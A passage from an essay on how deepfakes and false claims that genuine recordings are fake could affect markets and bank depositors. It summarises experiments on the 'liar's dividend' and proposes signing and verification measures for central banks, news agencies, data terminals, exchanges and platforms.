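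A fake statement may still influence people who have seen and accepted a denial. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), a deepfake continued to influence participants after a warning, including those who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task affected the result. A trader can reverse a position despite any lingering impression from the recording, but an uneasy depositor may still withdraw her savings.

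### When officials call genuine recordings fake

An official can also falsely deny a genuine statement. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that deepfakes give someone caught on a genuine recording, who can claim that it is fake. A governor whose real remark about a failing bank had leaked could try this. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on evidence before the International Criminal Court, observes that such a claim can be useful in a trial even if it never persuades the judges. In a market, it might need to work for only a few hours, until the official's allies had sold or the bank had found a buyer.

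The largest experiments found that falsely calling a true story misinformation works against written reports but mostly fails against video. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five studies of more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which a politician had made an embarrassing statement. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation, while others saw no reply. In the two studies that compared text with video, the false claim raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations among people who had read about the scandal. In one of them, the share who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Among people who had watched a video of the statement, the claim usually made no measurable difference. The exception was in November 2022, when politicians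 who blamed their opponents for the video gained 0.14 standard deviations of support.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 German speakers, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two US politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. The lie also made participants more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

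The two studies made different comparisons, which helps reconcile their results. Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology that admits to being drunk at work, while Schiff and colleagues compared their video claims with silence. Only about a sixth of the lie's advantage in the German experiment (0.20 of 1.22 points) came through the belief that the clip was fake, so much of the rest may reflect the harm done by confessing. The German experiment therefore doesn't show that a false deepfake claim beats saying nothing. However, it took place in early 2024, more than a year after the last American study, and by then deepfakes had improved and people were more used to the idea.

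In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most-liked comments on his post and found that 91.4% distrusted him and 1.9% believed him. Many commenters thought that AI could not have produced the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, an argument that is weaker now. Others already distrusted Ardol, which suggests that a respected central bank governor would find it easier to get away with the same lie. Popular comments on X are a poor sample of the Sudanese public.

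None of this research measured trading, but it suggests that an official could most easily disown a leak that reached traders as a written headline, with no recording to compare it with. People can also reject real footage without being encouraged to. AI videos of the 2026 Iran war led people to mistake a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister for a fake, according to Wikiwand's *Liar's dividend*, a weak source because it is a copy of an encyclopedia article.

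Signing makes it harder for an official to disown a decision, because the signature proves that the bank's key was used, but it can make a leaked recording easier to disown because the recording is unsigned. A central bank can reduce this risk by promising to sign only its decisions, and by stating that a missing signature is no evidence about an interview or a private conversation. It could also enter every denial in a public log. A governor who signed a false denial would then leave permanent proof of it, which would deter lying somewhat, though perhaps not enough in a panic.

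### Who would have to act

Central banks have to act first, because they must sign statements before anyone can check the signatures. Before an emergency, they would need to publish their certificates and their promise to sign statements, staff a duty line at night, and agree with finance ministries on who confirms a measure if one signing system fails. They should also sign the audio of emergency press conferences, such as the one in March 2020, when Powell answered questions by telephone and listeners had no signature to check.

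News agencies would have to store the certificates, publish signed measures at once, and hold unsigned recordings until someone answers the bank's duty line. Because agencies compete on speed, the rule about holding recordings will probably last only if the large ones adopt it together.

The companies that run data terminals could do more, and fewer parties would have to agree, because a few of these companies serve most professional traders. They could show the result of a signature check beside each official headline and send it to trading programs in machine-readable form. A firm could then set its programs to ignore unsigned emergency measures without writing its own checking software.

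When an official statement is disputed, exchanges could pause trading in bank shares or bond futures until the central bank issues its first signed notice, which takes seven minutes in the invented example. They could not pause the currency market, where most of the selling would happen.

Social media platforms reach the depositors whom none of these measures would protect. They could preserve the digital signatures on official clips. They could also use digital fingerprints to find copies of a recording the bank has disowned and attach its signed denial to them. Like the central bank, they would need someone with the authority to act on duty at all hours.
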